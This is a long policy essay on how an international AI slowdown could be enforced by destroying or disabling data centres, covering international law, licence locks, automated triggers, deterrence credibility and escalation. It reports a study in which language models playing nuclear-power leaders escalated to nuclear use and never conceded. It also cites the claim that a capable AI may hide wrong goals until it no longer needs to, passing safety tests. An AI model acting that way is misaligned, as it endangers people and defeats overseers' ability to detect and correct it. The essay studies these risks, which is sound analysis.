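Consent also has to come from every country whose territory might be struck. A treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that never agreed to it, so the MIRI draft's permission to use force against outsiders would have no legal effect on them. The attacker would still need Security Council authorisation or a claim of self-defence. Under Plan A, a Chinese strike on American data centres in Mongolia would also be force against Mongolia, so host countries such as Mongolia and Canada would have to sign the destruction clause themselves.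 Friedman objects that the scenario treats host countries as conveniences, when they would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees.

| Act | Is it force? | What could make it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stops renewing chip licences | Probably not, unless the shutdown kills people or causes physical damage | The treaty's terms, or the law of countermeasures |
| Owner's staff wreck their own chips | No | The law of the owner's country and the host |
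| Rival seizes or bombs a site whose host and owner agreed in advance | Yes, if consent has lapsed or was never valid | Continuing consent |
| A party bombs a site in a country outside the treaty | Yes | Security Council authorisation or self-defence |

Licence locks have a large legal advantage because the rival stops a chip by withholding a licence, which looks more like an embargo than an attack. Most governments read the UN Charter's ban on force as covering armed force but not economic pressure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of separate locks across each chip, but the rival would still stop the chip by sending nothing.

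Even if the treaty did not provide for it, letting a licence lapse might qualify as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state meet its obligations. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Letting a licence lapse is reversible, unlike bombing a building. The argument would weaken as AI came to run hospitals and power grids, because many governments judge a cyber operation by its effects, so a shutdown that killed people could count as a use of force.

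Plan A's planners hope that owners will destroy their own chips, so that "no bombs fly" (*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*). No state would then have used force to destroy the chips, although threatening an invasion might still be illegal. If the owners left the chips intact and a state attacked, it would also have to follow the laws of war, which protect civilian buildings. Scher and colleagues mention that an agreement could treat AI data centres as military facilities, which would make them easier to attack lawfully, even in wars unrelated to AI.

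### What a treaty council could add

An AI council could decide that a member had broken the treaty and suspend its licences, since the members would have consented to both powers. It would have much less power to order a bombing. The UN Charter requires even regional organisations to get the Security Council's authorisation before they take enforcement action, and an AI council could hardly claim more freedom. It would also have no forces of its own.

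How quickly a council can act depends on its rules. The MIRI draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, but a treaty could let a duty panel suspend licences within an hour and have the full council review the decision the next day. The panel would still need whichever government held the signing keys to carry out its order.

### Authority at home

In the United States, only Congress can declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited strikes without asking it. Government lawyers have defended these strikes when they served an important national interest and were too small to amount to war. Bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be hard to describe as too small to amount to war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some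 cases, unless Congress approves. Under the resolution, a treaty does not by itself authorise such action. Even if the Senate approved an AI treaty, Congress would need to pass a separate law stating which strikes the president could order.

Letting licences lapse would raise fewer problems because it involves no troops. Beijing may be able to decide faster. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) describes China's "Chairman Responsibility System", under which one person, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. An order to destroy data centres would probably come from the same office.

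Private owners would be unlikely to win compensation in American courts. In December 1941 the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that the government owed the companies nothing for the terminals, and it might rule the same way on chips that staff destroyed to keep them from China. The owner of the al-Shifa factory also sued, and the courts dismissed the case because they would not review the president's choice of target.

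A treaty could set up its own fund instead. The chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price, so the fund would need to be large. It should at least cover losses from false triggers. Otherwise companies would have strong reasons to lobby against the clause or move their chips to countries that have not joined.

### Settling the dispute before destroying anything

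The AI Futures Project's Plan A specifies how each government could destroy the other's compute, but not how they should settle a dispute first. In the scenario's dispute over continual learning, the American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements usually narrow what the parties can bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. The critique suggests that Plan A may omit a dispute procedure because any that Washington would accept would be unacceptable to Beijing.

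In reply, Kokotajlo's team said that it had debated how much structure to impose, and that open research and MACD would still be better than the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes how this might work. Each country keeps its own regulator, the regulators can see one another's rules, and they negotiate until the rules match.

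The reply is convincing when the plan is compared with an unrestricted race, but it does less to answer the critic's further point that a missing procedure could prevent the deal from being signed at all. Leaders would be accepting a definite risk that a rival could cripple their economy, to avoid a risk that may seem vague and distant. One of the plan's authors also sees about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or significantly degrades within ten years, which suggests that disputes will be serious.

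A formal court would not necessarily resolve disputes over new methods. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A standstill rule might do more. If either government objected to a new method, nobody could use it for 90 days while a joint technical panel studied it, and using it anyway would be a violation. Either government could block a method for bad reasons, but it would have to give up that method too. Inspectors would only need to find out whether anyone had used a method under objection.

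### The problem of a third frontier power

Mutual vulnerability is simplest between two powers that can each reach all of the other's new compute. Plan A seems unlikely to stay that simple, because the agreement 80,000 Hours describes begins with the United States and China and eventually includes every country with a major AI programme. Astral Codex Ten calls these other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", on the grounds that they can't do much with AI, but under Plan A they have 45 percent of the world's compute by 2040, more than either superpower, and the algorithms they would need are public.

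Davidson, writing in Forethought, raises a case in which the United States can reach only some of Europe's data centres and must rely on China to destroy the rest. If the United States could reach half and so halved the compute, the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb implies that an intelligence explosion would take about 60 percent longer, so a ten-day explosion would take about 16 days. Unless China destroyed the rest, the United States would have used force against its allies to gain about six days. China might refuse because it did not believe the evidence, even if it had no secret arrangement with Europe.

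With licence locks, control over chips need not depend on where they are. Chips in Europe could require messages from both Washington and Beijing to keep running, so that either government could stop them all. This makes a missed violation less likely and a false trigger more likely. If each government would independently act on 80 percent of real violations and 2 percent of false alarms, at least one would act on 96 percent of violations and about 4 percent of false alarms. If the chips stopped only when both governments acted, they would stop in 64 percent of violations and 0.04 percent of false alarms.

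Each new frontier power would make every country's chips depend on one more foreign government. Europe would expect the same power over American and Chinese chips, and neither the US nor China has an obvious reason to grant it. An agreement between two countries should therefore say what happens when a third reaches a set share of the world's compute, before that country has enough leverage to refuse.

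### The case for an automatic trigger

Davidson suggests that, as the compute overhang grows, governments might let AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. Such systems could act within minutes, and a violator could not count on political leaders being too divided or frightened to order an attack.

The argument that automating a threat can make it more believable comes from nuclear strategy. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) reason that a computer will not hold back because the consequences would be ruinous, unless somebody programs it to. They tested this argument on British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help Estonia. Some versions of the warning were vague, some explicitly threatened the use of nuclear weapons, and some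 added that an automated system would launch them.

Explicit threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. All three experiments gave some evidence that automation further increased both, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, while the members of parliament did not. The effect of automation on credibility seems real but modest, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that states adopt automated systems.

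### Doomsday machines and Perimeter

In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine, a device that would automatically destroy all life on Earth if an enemy took a specified action. It would be a terrifying deterrent, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it and a single mistake would kill everyone. An automatic system for destroying compute would do far less damage but have the same basic weakness, because any discretion that lets people stop a mistaken strike also gives a violator reason to hope they will stop a justified one.

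The Soviet Union built something more cautious. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, worked in steps, according to Schwartz and Horowitz:

1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership.
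4. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

A person therefore still made the final decision. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later explained that it was partly meant to calm the country's leaders. If they knew that retaliation was assured, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

Perimeter is a poor precedent for Davidson's idea. It responded to nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else, and it could wait for them because retaliation works even after the damage is done. A system guarding against an intelligence explosion would have to act on ambiguous evidence before the damage occurred. Perimeter is more like a licence lock, which also acts when an expected signal stops arriving.

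### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The best-known recent evidence on how AI systems handle such decisions is a King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

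At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. News reports often quoted this figure without explaining that all-out nuclear war was rare, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

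The effect of deadlines matters most for an automatic trigger. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerously aggressive in another. An AI system enforcing a slowdown would always face a deadline, because the intelligence explosion would be under way.

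Some of this would not carry over to an enforcement system, which would have the narrower job of comparing evidence with a rule. The models were playing to win territory, and some of their instructions warned that an opportunity might not come again. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. No people played the game for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The results are a good reason to test any enforcement system under time pressure, but they do not provide an error rate for one.

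Singer considers such studies a distraction because leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives. He adds that no data from real nuclear wars exist to train a system to make that decision, and that opponents could manipulate its inputs. Both problems apply equally to intelligence explosions. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not cover data centres, though the understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in November 2026 might.

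### Treaty-following AI

AI could also help enforce an agreement without controlling any weapons. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse a government's order to hide chips or start a forbidden training run. The same rule could make an agent in a military system refuse to join a strike the treaty did not allow.

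This would prevent some violations instead of punishing them, but a government planning to cheat could use other agents. Inspectors would need to confirm which agents were running and that nobody had retrained them. The proposal also deals mainly with agents that states deploy, whereas private companies do most frontier research. Its supporters acknowledge unresolved technical and legal problems, including how an agent should interpret an ambiguous treaty and whether a state is responsible for what its agents do. They suggest that a treaty could create a special tribunal to settle questions of interpretation. An agent could wait for the tribunal's ruling, but an automatic bomber trying to stop an intelligence explosion would not have time to do so.

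### Which errors automation removes and which it adds

An automatic trigger would not depend on a leader who might hesitate, give in to lobbying or be asleep and unreachable. If it responded only to violations listed in the treaty, and leaders had no separate way to order destruction, it would also prevent them from using the clause in a dispute over tariffs.

A drawback of automating the order is that software would apply its rules even in situations its programmers had not foreseen. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983 partly because the reported attack was implausibly small. Software would have done the same only if somebody had thought to make it check for that. An attacker could also study the system and feed it evidence that would trigger a strike. If both superpowers used similar models, the same flaw could make both of them strike at once.

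The AI enforcing the slowdown might also be untrustworthy. Governments would be slowing AI down because nobody yet knew how to make very capable systems reliably safe, but Davidson's remedy requires such a system to control weapons. The remedy might be needed before such a system could be trusted. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A would give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons only around 2040, after years of research on making them trustworthy, and its example is of an AI refusing to launch. That research would be far from finished in 2033, when, by the AI Futures Project's estimates, an intelligence explosion could already take as little as two weeks.

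Automating only the licence lapse would avoid most of these dangers, because officials could restart the chips after a mistake and people would still have to order any strike. But it would not be enough if the violator had disabled the locks, which is when Davidson's proposal would matter most.

Even then, leaving out human approval might save little time. Singer notes that leaders in nuclear command systems have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response. Officials on permanent duty, with authority agreed in advance, could presumably approve a strike on a data centre just as quickly, even during an intelligence explosion that lasted 14 hours. Davidson fears a delay of several days, which would come from leaders who had the evidence but could not bring themselves to act.

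## Whether a state would carry out the threat

Leaders may hesitate because a destruction clause also hurts the country that uses it. Under MACD, a government that destroys its rival's data centres must expect to lose its own in return. If it holds back, both countries keep their data centres and the violator continues its intelligence explosion.

Arms control faced a version of this problem before AI. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, which Roberts (2001) discusses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* A violator may hope to discourage the other side's response or withstand it. The injured country may also care more about its long-term policies than about punishing a past violation.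 Iklé concluded that governments must be visibly ready to make a "double sacrifice", by spending more on defence and risking an arms race. Under MACD, the enforcer would sacrifice its own data centres and, once fabs and robots are also targets, most of its economy.

### Davidson's third challenge

If the United States is the violator, Davidson's argument in Forethought runs as follows:

1. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody acts. The United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back, and mutual restraint is the result both want.
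2. MACD succeeds only if somebody acts. China has to destroy the American data centres, and its fear of retaliation now protects the violator.
3. The cost to China is certain, enormous and immediate, and it falls on citizens and companies.
4. Destruction does not help China win the race. The United States is already ahead, can copy its models elsewhere first, and has more compute in cold storage.
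5. China will therefore act only if it is convinced that a fast intelligence explosion carries an unacceptable risk of AI takeover. Both governments have to keep that conviction through changes of president and public mood.
6. If leaders are unsure and deliberate for a few days, they may be too late.

Retaliating after a nuclear attack doesn't bring back a country's cities, but a country that has lost them has much less left to protect than a state enforcing an AI slowdown. A closer parallel is the American promise to defend Western Europe, which meant risking American cities that the Soviet Union had not attacked. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, so the promise was never tested.

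Step 3 also assumes that China keeps its data centres if it does nothing. Davidson expects a defector to prepare to destroy the other side's data centres as soon as that side discovers its secret project. If China expects this, holding back won't save its data centres, so it may as well act. The threat is therefore weakest against a violator that leaves its rival's data centres alone and offers reassurances.

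Current norms would be a further obstacle to carrying out a threat under MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. A signed clause making destruction the penalty would help, because both sides would at least have accepted it.

### A rule for the decision

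A government that compares costs and benefits should destroy its rival's compute only if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the violation is real, *r* is the amount by which destroying the target would reduce the chance of disaster if the violation is real, *L* is the loss from a disaster, and *C* is the harm to the government's own country from destroying the target, including harm from retaliation.

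Suppose a government is 90 percent sure of a violation, thinks destruction would cut the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, and values the loss from disaster at 20 years of national output. The expected benefit of destruction is 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.6 years of output. The table compares this benefit with invented costs for two dates.

| | Early in the deal | Late in the deal |
|---|---|---|
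| Share of output lost | 10% | 80% |
| Time to replace what was lost | 3 years | 5 years |
| Cost, in years of output | 0.3 | 4 |
| Expected benefit, in years of output | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Decision | Destroy | Hold back |
| Smallest cut in the chance of disaster that would justify destruction | 1.7 points | 22 points |

The evidence and the danger are the same in both columns, and only the economy's dependence on AI differs. When that dependence is greater, the government needs a reduction in risk 13 times as large before it will act.

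The result depends heavily on *L*. If a government counts human extinction as a loss of 100 years of output instead of 20, a reduction in risk of about 4.4 percentage points would be enough for it to act late in the deal. Leaders who expect to leave office in two years may use a much lower *L*. The reduction in risk, *r*, could also change over time. A faster explosion raises *r* because it is more dangerous to leave alone, but *r* falls if the violator has already copied its models elsewhere.

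Political pressure would probably raise the threshold further. Davidson cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls and expects the pressure against carrying out MACD to be orders of magnitude greater. Leaders who don't want to carry out the threat can also persuade themselves that *p* is low. Roberts observed this among American allies, some of whom must have found it easier to dispute evidence of cheating than to support penalties for it.

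A violator could exploit a high threshold for enforcement by advancing in small steps, which Wildeford and Delaney call salami slicing. If each of ten steps adds three percentage points to the chance of disaster, each is far below the late threshold of 22 points, but together they add 30.

Late in the deal, destroying the data centres but sparing the fabs and robots would do much less economic damage, but the violator could replace its chips so quickly that *r* would be close to zero. Letting licences lapse looks more promising. If both countries' AI economies stopped for a week, each would lose about 0.015 years of output, and a cut in risk of less than a tenth of a percentage point would justify that loss. Leaders would be far more likely to take that step. However, the countries would have to reach a settlement within the week, and if the violator had disabled its locks, its rival would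 again have to decide whether to carry out the original threat.

### Who gains from mutual destruction

China in particular might not carry out the threat, because mutual destruction in 2040 would widen the American lead in compute from 1.75:1 to 10:1.

The table shows how that would affect a race. The times are based on the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb for compute and speed, and on the assumption that the United States would have needed a year with the compute it had before the deal.

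| | Active compute in 2040 | Cold storage | Explosion without destruction | Explosion after mutual destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% | 25 hours | 1 year |
| China | 20% | 8% | 37 hours | 5 years |
| Other countries | 45% | 12% | – | – |

If both countries started together, China would finish 12 hours behind the United States without MACD and four years behind with it. In August 2026 Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's podcast that ten times as much compute might make the explosion about three times faster, not five. On that estimate, China's explosion would take three years after destruction and the American one would still take a year, so China would be two years behind. If nobody destroyed anything, it would be about two days behind.

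So a Chinese government that mainly wanted to win the race would have good reason not to use MACD. One that mainly feared losing control of AI would have more reason to use it, because destruction would lengthen an American explosion from a day to a year. During that year it could negotiate, impose sanctions or wait for American opinion to change. Even a government that feared American domination might rather be losing badly in a longer race than have the race end before it could respond.

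On these figures, the American threat is more believable than China's. If China cheated, destruction would both slow the explosion and restore a large American lead. MACD would therefore deter China better than it would deter the United States. Iklé doubted that merely restoring the earlier balance would deter cheating well, since the cheater can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". An American government considering cheating might even expect the destruction to leave it further ahead in compute, although it would still lose much of its economy.

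These shares also assume that other countries lose their new compute. In 2040 total compute would be 10,000 times the pre-deal stock, and other countries would have 45 percent of it. If the United States and China destroyed only each other's data centres, the other countries together would have more than 5,000 times as much compute as the United States. Either superpower would hesitate to start an exchange that put other countries in the lead.

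### Kokotajlo's reply

When 80,000 Hours put Davidson's argument to Kokotajlo, he agreed that the losses would be huge and said this was intentional. Plan A has to avoid two extremes. If nobody could destroy a rival's compute, one country could do something that terrified the others and get away with it. If destroying compute caused little loss, developers would be limited to work that both the US and Chinese governments approved of. When the losses are huge, a government would carry out the threat only over something it feared even more.

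He also described how the threat could fail. In his scenario, the deal has worked for several years when a president who strongly favours AI takes office. Alignment research has made real progress, and some American companies say they now have a safe path to superintelligence and let their AI systems start improving themselves. China, Russia and the European countries are not convinced the path is safe, but they think things will probably be fine and are "too chicken" to wreck the world economy over an unlikely disaster, so they do not carry out the threat when the United States defies it.

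Kokotajlo considers even this a large improvement on the present race. Researchers have had extra years to study the systems and to criticise the companies' safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). The other governments have not destroyed the data centres, so they must have judged the risk to be fairly low. They must also believe that the United States will not use superintelligence to conquer them, and that the AIs' values will be reasonably good for their own countries. He told Lawfare that MACD was a fail-safe and that Plan A could go ahead without it, though at greater risk.

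### When fear is a poor guide to danger

According to the reply, a government's inaction is evidence that the danger is small. That is reasonable early in the deal, when even a modest fear would justify destruction. Late in the deal, inaction shows only that the government thinks the danger is below a very high threshold. In the worked example, a government that expected destruction to cut the risk of disaster by 15 percentage points would still not carry it out. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A itself at about 15%, and he compares accepting that chance to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

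A government can also underestimate the risk. Suppose it thinks destruction would reduce the chance of disaster by one percentage point when the true reduction is 40. In the example, it would hold back even early in the deal, when it would lose little by acting. This mistake is quite likely with advanced AI. Kokotajlo explains elsewhere in the interview that a capable system with the wrong goals may realise that they are wrong and hide them until it no longer needs to. Its test results could then look much like those of a safe system, and the companies could sincerely present them as proof of safety.

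Kokotajlo accepts that regulators may misjudge the danger. He argues that anyone who builds superintelligence faces the same problem, and that Plan A at least gives regulators more time and information. This is a good argument for Plan A over an unrestricted race, but it doesn't make the threat of destruction more reliable, because a regulator who underestimates the danger will not carry it out.

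Kokotajlo's comparison with the present race is also less certain than he suggests. If the threat fails, the slowdown will have been better than the race only if the extra years of safety research reduced the risk by more than the compute overhang increased it. That seems plausible to someone who, like Kokotajlo, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions, but less plausible to someone who thinks the risk is low.

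### Destruction for advantage or in an unrelated quarrel

The prospect of heavy losses prevents misuse only if whoever is considering it would suffer them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that China might not lose enough to be deterred if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Suppose the two economies are the same size, and AI accounts for 80 percent of American output but only 50 percent of Chinese output. Mutual destruction would leave China's economy 2.5 times as large as America's. Losing half its output should deter most governments, but one that cared mainly about its economic rank might accept the loss.

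A tenfold lead in cold storage could give American strategists a motive to carry out the threat. Each side could therefore believe it would gain an advantage, China in industry and the United States in AI. Both might be tempted to act at the same time, even though they could not both be right for long.

An unrelated war makes this worse, because a government at war counts its enemy's losses as gains. If it values each year of output the enemy loses at half a year of its own, the late cost of 4 falls to 2 when both lose the same amount. It may also expect to lose its data centres in the fighting anyway. Kokotajlo wants the new compute destroyed if a war over Taiwan ends transparency, so some wartime destruction would be what he intends. But a government could use that exception as a pretext, and other countries would have trouble telling the difference.

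The critique adds that Beijing might refuse the deal because an unstable American president could set off MACD for no good reason. Host countries are another risk. Kokotajlo says that Mongolia would gain power over the American data centres on its territory, since it too could destroy them. Mongolia would have to fear American anger, but it has no AI industry of its own to lose, so retaliation against its compute would not hurt it.

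In remarks quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says that MACD would give any one of two to five actors the power to start a global "compute winter". He prefers this to letting them switch off the people they dislike while sparing themselves. He is right that shared losses make the power harder to abuse, but they also make it harder to use against a real violation. Lowering *C* would strengthen the threat but also encourage misuse, so drafters cannot fix both problems by adjusting *C* alone.

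### Not building what may have to be destroyed

The hardware freeze that Davidson prefers would keep *C* low, because nobody would build the extra compute that governments might later have to destroy. AI would improve slowly through better software instead.

The disagreement with Kokotajlo is largely about which of two risks to take first. Many current models reason in readable text, called a chain of thought, which lets people check some of what they are doing. Future models may reason in "neuralese", an internal numerical form that is more efficient but unreadable to people. Under Plan A, developers would use growing compute to make readable models very capable, then have those models work on making neuralese safe. Under a freeze, less capable readable models would have to help with that work sooner. Davidson thinks somebody must make neuralese safe eventually, because banning it permanently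 would leave a permanent software overhang.

Kokotajlo prefers AI progress to come from hardware rather than software, both because he distrusts unfamiliar kinds of AI and because governments can destroy chips but cannot take back an algorithm. An intelligence explosion driven by software would therefore be harder to stop. A freeze on compute would also make it harder to use safe designs that need more compute. If a safe design needed ten times as much, a world still adding compute could supply it within a year or two, but under a freeze the design would slow everything down tenfold. A reader commenting on Forethought adds that software progress is less predictable than hardware progress, and that governments would struggle to agree on which research to allow.

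Davidson suggests that companies could partly address the leaking of software to covert projects by improving their security, favouring algorithms that work only with very large amounts of compute, and tailoring their software so closely to their own chips that it runs badly on other chips. A freeze would also give governments time to learn whether they can carry out MACD reliably and eliminate covert projects before anyone builds more.

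A government that doubts its successors would carry out the threat is in a stronger position if it starts with a freeze. Refusing permission for a new data centre is a much smaller decision than destroying thousands of working ones, and a mistaken refusal causes only a delay.

But a freeze on construction would work only if software advanced slowly. If better algorithms speed up an intelligence explosion as much as the equivalent number of extra chips would, efficiency gains of 25 percent a year for ten years would shrink a one-year explosion to about 11 weeks. If efficiency doubled every year over the same period, the explosion would take about three days, and there would be no new data centres to destroy. So a freeze also needs limits on what companies may run on the chips they already have, which inspectors would find much harder to check than a ban on construction.

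## How destruction could escalate to war

A government that destroys a violator's data centres can't control how the violator responds. MACD assumes that each side will destroy the other's new compute and then stop. But the violator might also attack ports or satellites. If it already has troops around its data centres, the two armies could be fighting before either government has decided to go to war.

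### What followed earlier attacks

No nuclear-armed state has bombed another to stop a weapons programme. The Soviet Union came closest in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried one out.

The states that have suffered such attacks were much weaker than China or the United States. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back after Osirak, and neither did Syria in 2007. Israel waited more than ten years to admit its raid on Syria, which made it easier for Syria to do nothing. After the American bombing of June 2025, Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at a US base in Qatar. That round of fighting ended, but a larger war began eight months later.

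Violence between nuclear powers has stayed limited before. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other's territory, including air bases, for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Crowds attacked US diplomatic buildings in China, and Washington apologised and paid compensation, but China did not respond with force. Deaths therefore need not lead to war. However, Washington could call the embassy bombing an accident, which it could not do for a strike under a destruction clause.

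There are fewer precedents for attacks on targets that also serve the armed forces. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud-computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. If China destroyed a commercial data centre that also handled military logistics, American officers might think a wider attack had begun. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring both countries' armed forces to keep essential systems on pre-deal chips, which are not targets under MACD.

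Cyberattacks can also spread beyond their targets. In 2017, the Russian malware NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. A cyberattack on an AI project could similarly spread unintentionally to hospitals or military networks.

### MAIM's escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to start with mild interference and increase it only if a rival persists. The table lists each level of interference they propose and what has happened at that level.

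| Step | What has happened before | Main risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Governments spy constantly and usually respond with expulsions or prosecutions | The target discovers preparations for sabotage |
| Covert sabotage | After Stuxnet, hackers working for Iran disrupted American banks' websites, possibly in revenge | The target blames the wrong country |
| Open cyberattack | The United States took a Russian propaganda firm offline in 2018, with no known military response | Damage spreads, or the target treats it as an armed attack |
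| Physical strikes | India and Pakistan stopped after four days in 2025 | Deaths and a fight over the site |
| Wider hostilities | Many wars, but none between the United States and China since both had nuclear weapons | Nuclear use |

To keep such a contest under control, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, make their data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. Remote sites would reduce deaths from an attack and make it clearer that the attacker wanted to destroy only AI hardware. Building new sites remotely would do little to reduce these risks at the many data centres already near cities.

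Hendrycks and Khoja argue that gradual pressure also reveals a state's intentions. A state that ignores several warnings and begins protecting its project against sabotage has shown that it means to continue, and its rivals can then justify stronger measures. But covert sabotage is a poor warning, because if engineers blame a failed training run on a software fault, their government learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

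The two sides may also disagree about how serious each step is. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might see an open cyberattack as a moderate step, while an American president might see it as one of the gravest. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that fear of nuclear retaliation could deter the sabotage, and that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

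Gradual escalation also takes time, and some American strategists have considered starting with severe measures. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Stokes wrote that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, even before China had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Stokes also wrote that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

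### RAND's critique and later work

The best-known warning about escalation came from the research organisation RAND in March 2025, days after the MAIM proposal appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that each side would watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread it. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

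In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace between the superpowers depended on each knowing that it could not get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires states to threaten first strikes permanently. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

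Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states towards force anyway, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it could no longer sabotage its rivals or steal from them. They say that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make this less likely. They also say that MAIM is designed to work differently from nuclear deterrence, because it stops a project early and needs no retaliation. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

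The reply is persuasive about the years before any treaty, when states will be able to sabotage one another whether or not strategists recommend it. It is weaker as a defence of announcing the threat, because a government told to expect an attack has a reason to put its forces on alert. The comparison with Iran also gives the reply little support, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and the attacks still led to a war.

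Another of RAND's objections applies less to MACD than to MAIM. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that under MAIM, a state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well carry on. Under MACD, a violator would lose most of its AI economy as well as the forbidden project.

In a later RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive attack. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms but heavily dependent on what leaders believe. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This finding comes from a framework of variables, because no such race has yet reached that point. If it is right, a leading country might be tempted to use a destruction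 clause to hold back competitors that had not broken the agreement.

The newsletter Import AI concluded from the study that convincing policymakers that AI will transform the world may itself make an attack more likely. A RAND exercise gives this some support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, reported that participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Yet MACD deters only leaders who take superintelligence seriously enough to destroy their own economies over it.

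*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes a simplified game-theoretic model of a race that happens only once, in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. A treaty could change the incentive to sabotage by giving both sides years of benefits to lose, but the incentive would return if they expected the treaty to collapse.

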